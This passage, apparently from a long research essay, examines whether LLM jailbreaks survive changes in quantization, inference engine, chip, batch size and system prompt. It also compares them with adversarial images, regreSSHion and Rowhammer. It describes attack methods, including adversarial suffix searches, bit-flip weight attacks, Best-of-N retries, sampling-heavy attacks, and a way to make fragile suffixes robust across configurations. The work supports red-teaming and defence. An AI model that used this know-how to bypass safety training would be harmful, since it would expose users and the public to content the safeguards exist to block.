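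A further test replaced greedy decoding with random sampling on Llama-2 and the newer Llama-3 8B, and recorded hits for 90% to 100% of requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling amplifies the differences between formats. But each copy sampled a new answer every round, so the program had up to 500 chances to find a split, and a split on one draw may not recur on the next. Without reruns, these figures can't distinguish attacks that depend on the configuration from those that depend on chance.

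They also traced where the two copies' internal values diverge on these inputs. The difference increased sharply at the input layer, in the early attention layers and near the output. Keeping those parts in higher precision might therefore remove many of the splits, but they did not test this.

### One suffix for every request

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) set a harder task in *Jagged Robustness*. They looked for a single suffix that would make the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, comply with harmful requests in general while the BF16 copy refused them. Their search kept working on a request until the loss for the opening of a compliant reply was below 0.5 in INT4 and above 2 in BF16. PrecisionDiff required no such margin and counted any crossing as a hit.

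They tuned a 20-token suffix on 24 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, and tested it on 426 others. The search took three hours on four A100 chips. They judged the answers separately with a language model trained to decide whether an answer fulfils the request and with a simple check for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

| Judge and prompt | BF16 complies | INT4 complies | Gap in points |
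|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, no suffix | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.22 |
| Model judge, with suffix | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.62 |
| Phrase check, no suffix | 38.26% | 46.24% | 7.98 |
| Phrase check, with suffix | 44.60% | 80.05% | 35.45 |

According to the model judge, the suffix made the INT4 copy comply with a net 9 more of the 426 requests and the BF16 copy refuse 14 more. Most of the increase in the gap between the copies therefore came from the BF16 copy refusing more often. According to the phrase check, the INT4 copy complied with 144 more requests.

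Reading the answers explains the discrepancy. In a sample of 64 test requests, the suffix raised the number of INT4 answers that opened with "Sure" from 2 to 37, and 41 answers followed a formatting instruction contained in the suffix. The number of BF16 answers that opened with a refusal rose from 14 to 33, and some BF16 answers included a remark that the request was unclear. The suffix pushed the two copies in opposite directions, but few of the extra INT4 answers contained the harmful material.

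Even the 13.62 figure calls for some caution, because the suffix widened the gap by 5.4 points, or 23 requests, and Agnihotri and colleagues give no confidence intervals. On the 24 requests used for tuning, the model judge found a gap of 25 points, so part of the effect did not carry over to new requests.

PrecisionDiff's figures shouldn't be taken literally, because PrecisionDiff also relies on a phrase check and applies it only to the first sentence of the answer. Wang and colleagues chose the first sentence so that a refusal followed by harmful text would count as safe. But an answer that begins with "Sure" and then says nothing useful counts as a jailbreak. The 84.0% and 99.5% therefore describe how often the search could split the openings of the answers. The rate for splits in harmful content is probably lower, and nobody has measured it. Scaling the figures down by the ratio of 13.62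 to 35.45 would be wrong, since the models, formats and suffixes all differ.

PrecisionDiff also tuned a separate suffix for each request and tested it only on that request, so a person who wanted answers to twenty questions would need twenty searches. A round took about ten seconds on two GPUs in Wang and colleagues' timing test, so 63 rounds would take roughly ten minutes. But someone with the weights and a laptop has no reason to care whether a BF16 copy elsewhere refuses. An attack that works at one precision and fails at another is useful mainly to testers, and to anyone who wants a jailbreak that the developer's own checks will miss.

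### When nobody is looking for a split

Before Agnihotri and colleagues added any suffix, the INT4 copy's compliance rate was already 8.22 points higher than the BF16 copy's. Converting the model made a bigger difference than the attack did.

It is hard to predict whether lower precision will make a model comply more or less often, though. In a separate test on 300 SORRY-Bench requests, with different prompting and a different judge, Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% in BF16, 13.33% in INT8 and 19.00% in INT4. With AWQ, another 4-bit method, it complied with only 11.00%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to lose its safeguards in INT4, as its compliance rose from 56.67% to 77.56%. But Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of its INT4 answers as incoherent because they were so repetitive, so some of the answers counted as compliant may have been incoherent.

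Quantization can also make a model's refusals materially worse while its quality scores hold. Kadadekar identified ten such cases in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), and a second AI judge confirmed all ten. A company that checks only whether the quantized model still writes well would approve it.

Sharper failures can occur when an engine compresses the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save a model from reprocessing earlier text, even though the weights stay the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that refusals collapsed in unmodified models when cache precision fell to 4 or 3 bits. In one test, a model complied with every harmful request in two sets, and its speed did not reveal the problem. Runs with three different seeds produced identical outputs under deterministic decoding, so these failures depend on the configuration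 rather than chance.

That test also used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. Some "lossy" versions accept drafted tokens that a strict check would reject. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such deviations early in a response can turn a refusal into compliance while scores on general benchmarks hardly change.

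These results concern requests that a model refuses in one setup and answers in another. A separate question is whether a jailbreak that already works will keep working when the setup changes. The most direct test of this altered the model's weights rather than its prompts. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) flipped 150 bits in the FP16 weights of two small models, which then answered most harmful requests with no special prompt. An attacker who shares a machine with the model might do this by disturbing its memory. The researchers then quantized the damaged models and measured the attack success rate again.

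| Model | Attacked, FP16 | Then FP8 | Then INT8 | Then INT4 | Never attacked, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.9% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 39.6% | 16.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 86.8% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 62.3% | 8.2% |

Both 8-bit formats left the attack essentially intact. INT4 lowered compliance by 45.3 points in one model and 24.5 in the other, but both still complied far more often than INT4 copies that had not been attacked. Zahran and colleagues had chosen each flip to make full harmful answers more likely, and the damage carried over to requests they had not used in the search. An attack that strong can weaken considerably and still work, but a suffix that only just works could easily fail under INT8, even though these attacks survived.

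### Engines, chips and batches

Pape and colleagues found an 8.9-point spread in jailbreak success across inference engines on one model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. Its safeguards were already weak, since 51.8% of the jailbreak prompts worked under vLLM. Llama 3.1 8B, on which 2.0% worked under vLLM, stayed robust in every engine. Each result is an average over twelve seeds, and vLLM's standard deviation on the weaker model was only 1.1 points, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the spread.

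Rounding may not explain the 8.9-point gap either. Pape and colleagues don't report checking whether the hidden defaults behind their largest mathematics gaps also caused this one. The gap therefore measures what happens when people install different engines and leave the settings alone. This is useful to know because many people do that, but it is weak evidence about arithmetic.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If ten jailbreaks stop working in a new engine and ten others start, the success rate stays the same. Pape and colleagues found that switching off an optimisation sometimes left a benchmark score exactly the same even though individual answers differed. They don't say how many individual jailbreaks still worked after a change of engine.

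Changing the chip affected scores less than changing the engine. When Pape and colleagues repeated their mathematics tests on an L40 instead of an H100, no engine's score moved by more than one point for either model, while the engines still differed from each other by up to 17 points. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia GPUs of the same architecture. The output tokens differed in about 58% of calls in the main tests, but accuracy never moved by more than one percentage point, and all nine conclusions under review held.

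Neither of these chip comparisons involved an attack, but they suggest that the wording of an answer often changes between chips while its substance rarely does. A jailbreak that succeeds by a clear margin should therefore usually still work on another chip, even if the wording of the answer changes. If complying and refusing are nearly tied at the first token, a change in that token can also change whether the model complies.

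The best available figure for batch size is Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, measured on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The test set included jailbreak-style prompts, but nobody had tuned them to sit on the boundary. Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in the batch matter and found no overall effect. But that test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 points, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 went from safe to unsafe, which is lopsided enough to justify a larger study.

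The best predictor of these flips was how often a model's output changed at all when the batch changed (a correlation of 0.91 across 15 models). The type of safety training had no detectable relationship with the flips. As a quick first check, testers can compare harmless outputs at two batch sizes before running any attacks. Kadadekar advises them to test quantization before batching, since its effects were much larger in related studies on the same software.

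### Differences between identical runs

A difference between two setups is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same setup. Differences between runs are often small. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GPU randomness in a standard jailbreak benchmark is usually negligible, and that it changed attack success by no more than 1% to 3% for the models it affected.

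The same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on another even when the settings stay the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an experiment with 49 attempts per prompt, under settings equivalent to greedy decoding. Each prompt should have worked every time or never, but some worked only part of the time, possibly because the software had split the models across several GPUs.

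Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, found much more drift. They ran a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, five times on the same 202 harmful requests, with the same prompts, seed and judge. The number of successful attacks ranged from 35 (17.3%) to 50 (24.8%). They attribute this to BF16 rounding and nondeterministic GPU operations. This is plausible, especially because the model first had to solve an unrelated visual puzzle with an image tool, which gave small differences time to grow. But they don't report repeating the runs in FP32 or with a fixed order of addition, either of which would have tested the explanation.

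The size of the drift is surprising. If every request had an independent 20.3% chance of success in every run, the standard deviation between runs would be

√(0.203 × 0.797 / 202) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

Tian and colleagues observed a drift of 3.05. It should have been much smaller if most requests had a fixed outcome and only a few near-ties varied. So either a large share of these jailbreaks depended on chance, or something shifted whole runs at once. Five runs are too few to tell which. In a pipeline like this one, a seven-point difference between single runs on two different chips would not show that the chip mattered. The 5.4 points that Agnihotri and colleagues' suffix added would not stand out from this drift either, though their setup was simpler and may drift less.

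### Which changes break an attack

An ordinary jailbreak will probably survive a change of batch size, a move between similar chips, or a switch to an 8-bit format, although the evidence for 8-bit formats comes mainly from altered weights. Four-bit formats are much less predictable: they can weaken an existing attack or make a model answer requests that it used to refuse. The effect of a new engine is hard to predict until someone has compared its default settings with the old one's. PrecisionDiff's suffixes are designed to fail in the other format, so they show that format-dependent attacks are easy to make in small open models, but not that such attacks are common among the jailbreaks people actually use.

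The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message, can affect an attack's success far more than the precision, chip or software. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack and the numerical settings fixed and changed only the system prompt, using harmless personality descriptions. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, and that of another on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. These are the extremes from 21 combinations of model and attack, but in 18 of them at least one description made the attack more successful. When a jailbreak that worked in a laboratory fails on a real product, the product's system prompt is a more likely cause than its chips.

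None of these studies ran the obvious experiment, which is to collect a few hundred working jailbreaks of different types, rerun each one across combinations of formats, engines, chips and batch sizes, and report how many still work after each change. Most also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues say their findings may not extend to proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models or services that split one model across many chips.

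There is no good basis for guessing how the largest commercial models would behave. Llama 3.1 8B's steadiness across engines hints that better safety training may give them wider margins, but their providers may also use aggressive compression that outsiders can't see. The nearest evidence is about provider updates, which can also break an attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that the success rate of automated suffixes on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Only the provider can test the chip's effect separately, by changing the chip while keeping the model fixed.

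## Whether fragile attacks become reliable ones

A jailbreak that works in only one setup today may be an early version of one that works everywhere, and a low severity score would then soon be out of date. It may also never improve. Image recognition researchers had a similar disagreement in 2017 over whether someone could alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car would miss it.

### Stop signs and a turtle

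In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested three standard methods of altering an image. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures so that YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects, would fail to detect the sign. They then printed the signs on office paper and photographed the printouts from two short distances, which represented several metres of road because the printouts were much smaller than real signs.

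| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a slower search for the smallest change | 34% | 33% |

From half a metre, the many-step method more than halved the detection rate. From 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, probably because the camera could no longer pick up the fine pattern, but this comparison is weak because the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs. Against a separate program that only classified signs, however, the one-step alterations, which were coarser, worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues claimed that each alteration has a distance at which it works best.

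They also fixed altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one case the detector called the sign a sports ball for two frames and identified it correctly in all the rest. A car could therefore take a majority vote over many frames, much as SmoothLLM does over altered copies of a prompt.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, which leaves open whether someone could make an image that works under most viewing conditions. Lu and colleagues wrote that these attacks might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact", but only if nobody could make such an image.

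Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that someone could, at least against a classifier. An ordinary search fools the network on one exact image, so there is no particular reason for the result to survive a new angle. Their method, expectation over transformation, puts the changes of view inside the search. It looks for the altered image *x*′ that maximises

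E[log P(target label | *t*(*x*′))] − λ E[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))].

Here *x* is the original image and *t* is a random change of view, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, from a range the attacker chooses. E is the average over that range. The first term is high if the network gives the attacker's label from most views. The second term penalizes visible changes, where *d* measures how different the two images look and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, the program draws some random views, works out how to improve the image for each, and makes the change that helps most on average. An ordinary search does the same with only one view.

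Athalye and colleagues first altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random changes of size, angle, brightness, position and noise. The classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time and the right one 0.9% of the time. For 200 textured objects in a simulation, it gave the attacker's label 83.4% of the time on average, although the attack worked far less often on some objects. They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from many angles.

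| Printed object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, altered to look like a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, altered to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled the unaltered prints correctly every time.

The turtle result doesn't fully answer Lu and colleagues. It fooled a classifier, which only has to name what is in the picture, whereas a car's detector also has to find it. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, while Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance, so the turtle is much better evidence about angles than about distance. But five months after the stop-sign paper, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that they had made physical objects that fooled YOLO and a second detector, although this took large alterations.

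Lu and colleagues' measurements were sound, but they covered attacks that nobody had tried to make robust, so they provided little evidence about attacks designed to be robust. Likewise, a developer who reruns a suffix on a second chip and sees it fail learns little about suffixes designed to work across chips.

Expectation over transformation generally requires a bigger alteration to cover a wider range of views, and if the range is too wide, no alteration will work. The alteration may also fail for views outside the range. Within the range, Athalye and colleagues conclude that defences based on random changes to the input are not secure, because an attacker can include those changes in the search. SmoothLLM, a defence of this type for text, has withstood one adapted search, so success with images doesn't necessarily carry over to prompts.

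### A race won once in 10,000 tries

Software security has a longer record of attacks that looked too unreliable to matter. *regreSSHion* (Qualys, 2024) describes a flaw (CVE-2024-6387) in OpenSSH, which many Linux servers use for remote login.

The server gives each visitor 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts the program wherever it is, and the code that handles the alarm writes a log entry, which needs memory. If the alarm goes off while the program is halfway through dividing up a block of memory, the program's records of what is stored where are inconsistent. Data that the attacker sent earlier can then determine what the server runs next, and the attacker gets full control without a password.

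The alarm almost never goes off at that moment. Qualys, a security company, needed about 10,000 tries on average to hit it. A server that accepts 100 connections every 120 seconds allows that many tries in three to four hours. The attacker must also guess where a system library sits in memory, and the guess is right about half the time, so the whole attack takes six to eight hours on average.

Even this success rate took a lot of work. Qualys began with a version of OpenSSH from a 2005 Linux release and at first never won the race. The researchers then found that one connection could contain 24 vulnerable moments instead of one, and won after about a month. Next, they used the server's responses to work out whether they had sent their last byte too early or too late, which cut the average time to about a week. When they moved on to the current version, a random delay in the responses made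 this method unusable, so they had to find another way to measure the server's timing.

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.1 on its *CVE-2024-6387* page, with High attack complexity. It names the unpredictable race condition as the main reason for not rating the flaw higher, and adds that thousands of retries give defenders a chance to notice the attack. The score would have been 9.8 with Low complexity and all other ratings unchanged, so the unreliability lowered it by 1.7 points and left the flaw in the High band. That seems about right for an attack that takes several hours.

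All this applies to 32-bit systems. On 64-bit systems, which most servers now use, the location of the library is much harder to guess. Qualys had started on a 64-bit attack but put it aside to report the flaw. *Serious vulnerability fixed with OpenSSH 9.8* quotes the release announcement, which said that such an attack was possible but undemonstrated, and that the existing attacks were expected to improve. In *Re: CVE-2024-6387*, a message sent to a security mailing list almost a month later, Solar Designer (2024) still knew of no public exploit for any version. Many people had copied a program that looked like one, but it didn't work, and someone had used a variation of it as bait to spread malware.

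A month is too short to conclude that the 64-bit attack will never become practical. The flaw's earlier history is a better example of an attack that stayed impractical. Mark Dowd reported the same race in 2006 and warned that it might let attackers run their own code. OpenSSH's developers fixed it, then accidentally reintroduced it in October 2020. Qualys knew of no successful attack on the 2006 flaw before its own, and by then the affected systems were about 18 years old. So as far as is publicly known, the original flaw stayed impractical to exploit for as long as it mattered. The lack of a public attack may be partly because the fix left researchers little reason to keep working on it, and an attacker with a working exploit would have had good reason to keep it secret.

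### From random bit flips to full control

Rowhammer began as a hardware fault. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows can disturb the charge in neighboring rows until some bits flip between 0 and 1. Yoongu Kim and colleagues measured the effect in 2014 and suspected that someone could turn it into an attack. Most people still considered it a reliability problem, according to *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (Seaborn and Flake, 2015), apparently because the flips seemed random. People now see small differences between runs of a language model in a similar way, as a nuisance for anyone trying to reproduce a result.

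Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, described two working attacks, one of which let an ordinary program take over a Linux machine. It worked because a memory cell that flips once will probably flip again. The attacking program hammers its own memory and records which cells flip. It keeps only those in a useful position, then gets the system to store a sensitive table there. This table lists the memory that a program may use. One flipped bit can give the program access to its own table, and through that to everything else in memory.

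The attack still depended on the individual machine. Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of 29 laptops and on none of the desktops they tried. Six of the laptops were the same 2013 model with memory from the same manufacturer, but only two of them had flips. On another laptop, a firmware update raised the time needed for a flip from under five minutes to almost forty.

Manufacturers have since added defences, and researchers have repeatedly got past them. Newer memory refreshes the neighbours of any row that is accessed unusually often, so attackers hammer decoy rows to draw refreshes away from their real targets. *Phoenix*, which The Hacker News (2025) attributes to researchers at ETH Zürich and Google, caused bit flips in all 15 DDR5 memory devices tested. It took full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

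The fault also affects the graphics cards that run AI models. On one Nvidia card, earlier attacks caused between 16 and 758 bit flips per gigabyte. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused more than 114,000 on the same model. Nvidia recommends error-correcting memory as the main defence, which repairs single flipped bits. But with so many flips, two or three sometimes land close together, which let Lin and colleagues take control of a system with error correction switched on.

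However, criminals don't necessarily use an attack just because it is reliable. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense"), reported in October that AMD had slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer, although there had been no real incidents. More than a decade after the first working exploits, ordinary users were getting slower memory to defend against an attack known only from research. People who count only attacks that work under ordinary conditions as vulnerabilities can fairly cite Rowhammer too.

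A recent attack on image classifiers is more relevant to chip-dependent jailbreaks. Other researchers had planted backdoors in running models by flipping bits of their weights, but they did not consider which bits a given memory chip would actually flip, so their results varied a lot from chip to chip. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) first maps the target chip's weak cells, then arranges the weights in memory so that the flips help the attacker. On three ordinary chips, the backdoor worked on close to 90% of inputs containing its trigger, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83%.

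The arrangement still has to suit the particular chip, so the reliable part is the procedure that produces it. PrecisionDiff is similar. Each of its suffixes is meant to fail in one number format, but the program finds such suffixes for most requests. One suffix can have a low severity score while the method that produces them has a much higher one.

### What is behind a near-tie

regreSSHion and Rowhammer both looked unreliable because success depended on something the attacker couldn't see at first. For regreSSHion this was the exact moment at which a server was handling memory, and for Rowhammer it was the location of the weak cells. The attackers improved their odds by learning the hidden fact or by starting afresh and trying again. Behind each attack there was a definite fault, which was there on every attempt, including the thousands that failed.

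Some of this applies to language models. The chip and batch size on a public service are hidden, but an attacker may be able to learn them or wait for them to change. However, the model may have no underlying fault for the attacker to find. The invented scores in the near-tie example, 20.125 for "I" and 20.000 for "Sure", could come from one odd string of text that happens to bring the two scores together, while any rewording of the request gives a clear refusal, such as 24 to 17. Or every wording of the request could score close to 20 to 20, because training taught the model to refuse this subject only weakly.

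The rounding error looks the same in both cases. In the first, someone who learns everything about the server gets only one answer. In the second, the near-tie reflects a broader weakness, and a fragile jailbreak is an early sign of more reliable ones.

Jia and Rinard proved that even well-trained image classifiers have near-ties, so the existence of one doesn't show whether a fragile attack will become reliable. Installing a patch removed the OpenSSH race, but retraining a model may only move its near-ties to other inputs.

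A successful attack on a language model also gains the attacker less. An attacker who wins the OpenSSH race controls the server, but one who changes the first word of a model's answer from "I" to "Sure" has changed only that word. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, many INT4 answers opened with "Sure" and then contained little or nothing harmful, so a more reliable version of such an attack would produce useless answers more often.

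Seaborn and Dullien write that many bugs that appear hard to exploit have turned out to be exploitable. That is a good reason not to dismiss a fragile attack, but it doesn't show how many unreliable bugs stayed unreliable, since few people write about those. Rowhammer and regreSSHion are famous because they worked, so they show that a fragile attack can become reliable but can't be used to estimate how often one does.

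### Telling a first draft from a dead end

The easiest check is to reword the request. A tester can write a few dozen versions with the same meaning, run them on the copy of the model that refuses, and measure how much more likely it is to refuse than comply with each. If the margin is small for every version, the model only barely refuses that request, but if it is small for only one wording, the near-tie is probably a coincidence.

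Existing results suggest that some fragile attacks reflect weak refusals and others are coincidences. In Larsen's tests, outcomes were far less stable for requests for copyrighted text than for other requests. This suggests that models refuse some subjects more weakly, although inconsistent judging might explain part of the difference. The flips Kadadekar found when batch size changed look more like coincidences, because their frequency tracked how often a model's output changed in general, not its type of safety training.

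Whether more searching would make a fragile suffix reliable depends on how the search ended. If the program stopped at its first success, further rounds may well help, as they tended to with ordinary Greedy Coordinate Gradient in Wang and colleagues' tests. But if the search reached its limit and the last few hundred rounds brought no improvement, the near-tie may be the best that this kind of search can do. Readers can't tell which happened from a report that includes only the finished suffix.

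A stronger test is to apply expectation over transformation to numerical configurations. The random views become number formats, chips and batch sizes, and the search lowers the average loss over all of them:

average loss = E[−log P*c*(willing opening | request + suffix)],

where *c* is a configuration drawn from the chosen set and P*c* is the probability that the model gives in that configuration. PrecisionDiff and Agnihotri and colleagues' search both reward a refusal in one format, so their results can't show how hard it is to find a suffix that works in all.

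Making a fragile attack reliable is probably easier than fooling a camera from every side. Changing the chip usually moves a score very little, while turning a turtle over changes almost the whole picture. An attack with a lead of a few rounding steps might therefore work on most chips and batch sizes without any averaging. Athalye and colleagues also had to keep the turtle looking like a turtle, whereas a suffix can be gibberish. Four-bit formats can shift scores much further, so the search would have to include them.

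The closest experiment only partly supports this. Li and colleagues' tampered adapter worked reasonably well under all five quantization methods only when they trained it against all of them. But an attacker who trains an adapter can adjust a very large number of weights, while one who sends a prompt can choose only a few dozen tokens. A suffix may have too few tokens to work on five copies of a well-trained model at once.

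Even a successful search wouldn't prove that the fragile suffix helped, because the program may find a reliable suffix from any starting point on a weakly protected model. The tester should therefore run the search twice on the same request, once from the fragile suffix and once from scratch, with the same limit on rounds. If the first run needs 40 rounds and the second needs 400, the fragile suffix gave the attacker a head start, and a developer would be wrong to dismiss it. If both need about 400, the fragile suffix contributed nothing, and the report should instead describe the model's weakness to this kind of search.

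If neither run succeeds, a low severity rating is reasonable for now. The rating should state which search method the tester used and how many rounds it ran, because a better search could find a reliable version of the attack. Expectation over transformation did this for adversarial images that had worked from only one angle.

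## What repeated attempts and knowledge of the setup give an attacker

A fragile attack can be useful without ever becoming reliable, because an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success in *n* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If tries are independent, an attack with a 1-in-20 chance of working on each try will more likely than not have worked at least once after 14 tries. Tries of configuration-dependent attacks often aren't independent. For example, under greedy decoding on a frozen setup, every try gives the same result.

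### Two attacks and fifty tries

Suppose a service runs on a mixture of servers. Attack X succeeds 95% of the time on servers that carry 5% of the traffic, and never works elsewhere. Attack Y succeeds 5% of the time on every server. On a single try, their success rates are almost the same, 4.75% for X and 5% for Y. Over fifty tries, the result for X depends on how the service assigns requests to servers.

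| How the fifty tries reach the servers | X succeeds at least once | Y succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Each try goes to a random server | 91% | 92% |
| Ten sessions of five tries, each session on one random server | 40% | 92% |
| All fifty tries go to one random server | 5% | 92% |
| The attacker picks a susceptible server | Nearly 100% | 92% |

An attacker who stays on one server has a 95% chance of being on the wrong one, where no number of tries will help. For *s* sessions of *m* tries each, the general formula is

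P(at least one success) = 1 − [E((1 − *p*꜀)ᵐ)]ˢ,

where *p*꜀ is the success rate on server *c* and E averages over the servers by their share of traffic. Y has the same *p*꜀ everywhere, so only the total number of tries matters. For X, almost everything depends on the number of sessions, because one or two tries are enough to show whether a server is susceptible.

### Ten thousand versions of one request

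Attackers can also change the text slightly before each try. Hughes, Price and colleagues automated this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using random changes such as odd capitalisation. Their program keeps sending altered requests until a classifier flags an answer as harmful or the program reaches a limit. The researchers then checked the flagged answers by hand.

With up to 10,000 tries per request, the method got GPT-4o to give harmful answers to 89% of 159 requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Both were among the leading models of 2024. A single unaltered request to Claude worked 0.6% of the time. On GPT-4o, 100 tries cost $9 and gave a 50% success rate.

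Hughes and colleagues found that the share of requests broken within *N* tries roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, which implies a *b* of about 0.28. If every request had been equally hard, 41% after 100 tries would have meant more than 99% after 1,000. The real curve rises much more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes the same kind of curve when models retry mathematics problems.

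A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It consistently underestimated success against the models that turned out to be easiest to break. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) suggests this may be because the exponent slowly rises with *N*. If so, a power law with a fixed exponent understates what a patient attacker can achieve. Biroli tested this on five open models, mostly by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do on a commercial service. Biroli's formula also separates new versions of a prompt from repeats of the same version, much as the formula above separates sessions from tries.

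The successful prompts were unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues resent them at temperature 1, the prompts worked 46.0% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24.3% on GPT-4o and 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, most either worked consistently or failed consistently. Sending an unaltered request 500 times at temperature 0 hardly raised the success rate, so numerical noise on these services helped attackers very little with ordinary requests. The noise could help more with a suffix that an automated search has already pushed close to a tie.

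### A hundred tries that were really one

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed up this work in *Depth, Not Breadth* and found a problem in their own experiment. They compared Best-of-N's spelling changes with an attack that presents the request as a programming task, and gave each attack 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. The programming attack always uses the same text for a given request, and they had set the model to temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 answers to each programming prompt differed only through batching noise on the server. The researchers had in effect made one attempt 100 times, but reading the answers didn't reveal this because every answer was genuine.

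They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. They also recommend counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by the number of tries. The main repaired runs scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low score is a warning sign, unless a filter is returning the same standard refusal each time. A high score is less reassuring than it seems, because batching noise can change the wording of an answer without changing whether the model complies.

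To calculate the success rate for a smaller number of tries, Zhang and colleagues count the successes *k* among *M* stored answers to a request. The chance that *N* of those answers, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

which they average over all requests. The calculation is exact for the stored answers, whatever produced them. It describes an attacker's chances only if those answers came from separate attempts.

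The repaired results show that an average over tries can be misleading. On Gemma-2-9B, a defence called SAGE, which tells the model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of the programming attack's tries, while a separate classifier stopped only 95.6%. Yet the attack got past SAGE at least once on 12 of the 100 requests, and past the classifier on 10. These figures imply an average of about 44 successes per request that got past the classifier, but only about two per request that got past SAGE. The classifier always gives the same result for the same text, so it fails a little like X, whereas SAGE has the model judge the request afresh on every try, so it fails more like Y.

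Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the number of requests that got past SAGE from 12 to none on Gemma and from 59 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B. Without any defence, the number of successful requests on Llama fell only from 96 to 83. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step, though they did not measure how much this would slow responses or how many requests it would wrongly refuse.

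Many of the successes were also less serious than the headline suggests. In an earlier round on the same Llama model, 67 requests beat SAGE, but only 24 produced details that someone could use.

More tries also give an automated judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, 100 tries will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated harmful requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter AI judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Even 42% is high for unchanged requests, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

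### Searching less and sampling more

Most automated searches use nearly all their computation to improve the prompt, then generate one answer with greedy decoding. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker often does better to stop searching early and sample many answers, because one round of Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes as much computation as generating about 92 answers of 256 tokens. On four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation. In the best cases, it matched the old success rate with a hundredth of the computation.

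The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. After 250 rounds of search, the attack success rate with one answer per request was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, the rates were 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama.

One search that Beyer and colleagues tried makes the model's choice of first token as close to random as possible, whereas an ordinary search promotes a particular opening such as "Sure". On Llama 3.1 8B, its prompts succeeded 29% of the time with one sampled answer and 84% with 50. An attacker who can sample freely may therefore have no reason to turn a near-tie into a reliable attack.

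### What an attacker can find out about the server

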